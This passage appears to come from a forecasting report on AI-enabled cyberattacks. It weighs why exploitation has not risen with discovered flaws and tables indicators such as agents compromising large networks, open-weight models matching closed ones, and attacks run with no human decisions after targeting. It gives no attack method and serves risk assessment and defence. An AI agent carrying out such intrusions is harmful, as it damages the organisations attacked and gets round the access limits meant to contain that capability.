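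At least three things could explain why attacks have not yet risen in line with the number of discovered flaws. Attackers may be slow to change methods that still work. Safeguards and restricted access may be preventing them from using the best models. Or defenders may be fixing flaws quickly enough to offset the faster discovery. The warnings may have helped defenders do this, in which case a forecast of more attacks could fail partly because people acted on it.

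### Signs that should change a forecast

| Forecast | Signs that should raise it or bring it forward | Signs that should lower it or push it back |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Agents finish a range while defenders disconnect captured machines | Success rates collapse once defenders respond |
| | Agents reach a chosen target in a network of hundreds or thousands of machines, starting from outside | Agents stall on larger networks even with much larger budgets |
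| | A model solves Elite challenges on FrontierCyber | Several new generations of models make no progress on them |
| Spread | An open-weight model finishes Zero Energy by mid-2027 | None has done so by the end of 2027 |
| | The delay falls below four months | The delay grows beyond ten months, or developers stop publishing their strongest models |
| Real harm | The share of flaws that attackers exploit rises while the total stays high | The share falls as defenders install fixes faster |
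| | Investigators document advanced attacks in which people made no decisions after choosing the target | Investigators keep finding people at the important steps |
| | Serious incidents rise soon after strong open-weight models appear | Serious incidents stay level for a year or more after that |

A rise in reported incidents could come from better detection or new reporting rules, so it should change a forecast less than detailed investigations of how intruders got in. In January 2024 the NCSC suggested watching for attacks that become more numerous, more complex and more damaging. It is harder to explain all three by changes in reporting alone.

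Open-weight models should provide the clearest test of the rival explanations for 2026. If they reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, safeguards on closed models will no longer keep that capability from attackers. A rise in serious attacks within months would suggest that limited access had been holding attackers back. If attacks did not rise for a year or more, slow adoption and faster patching would be better explanations. Figures on how quickly organisations install updates could then help distinguish between those two explanations.
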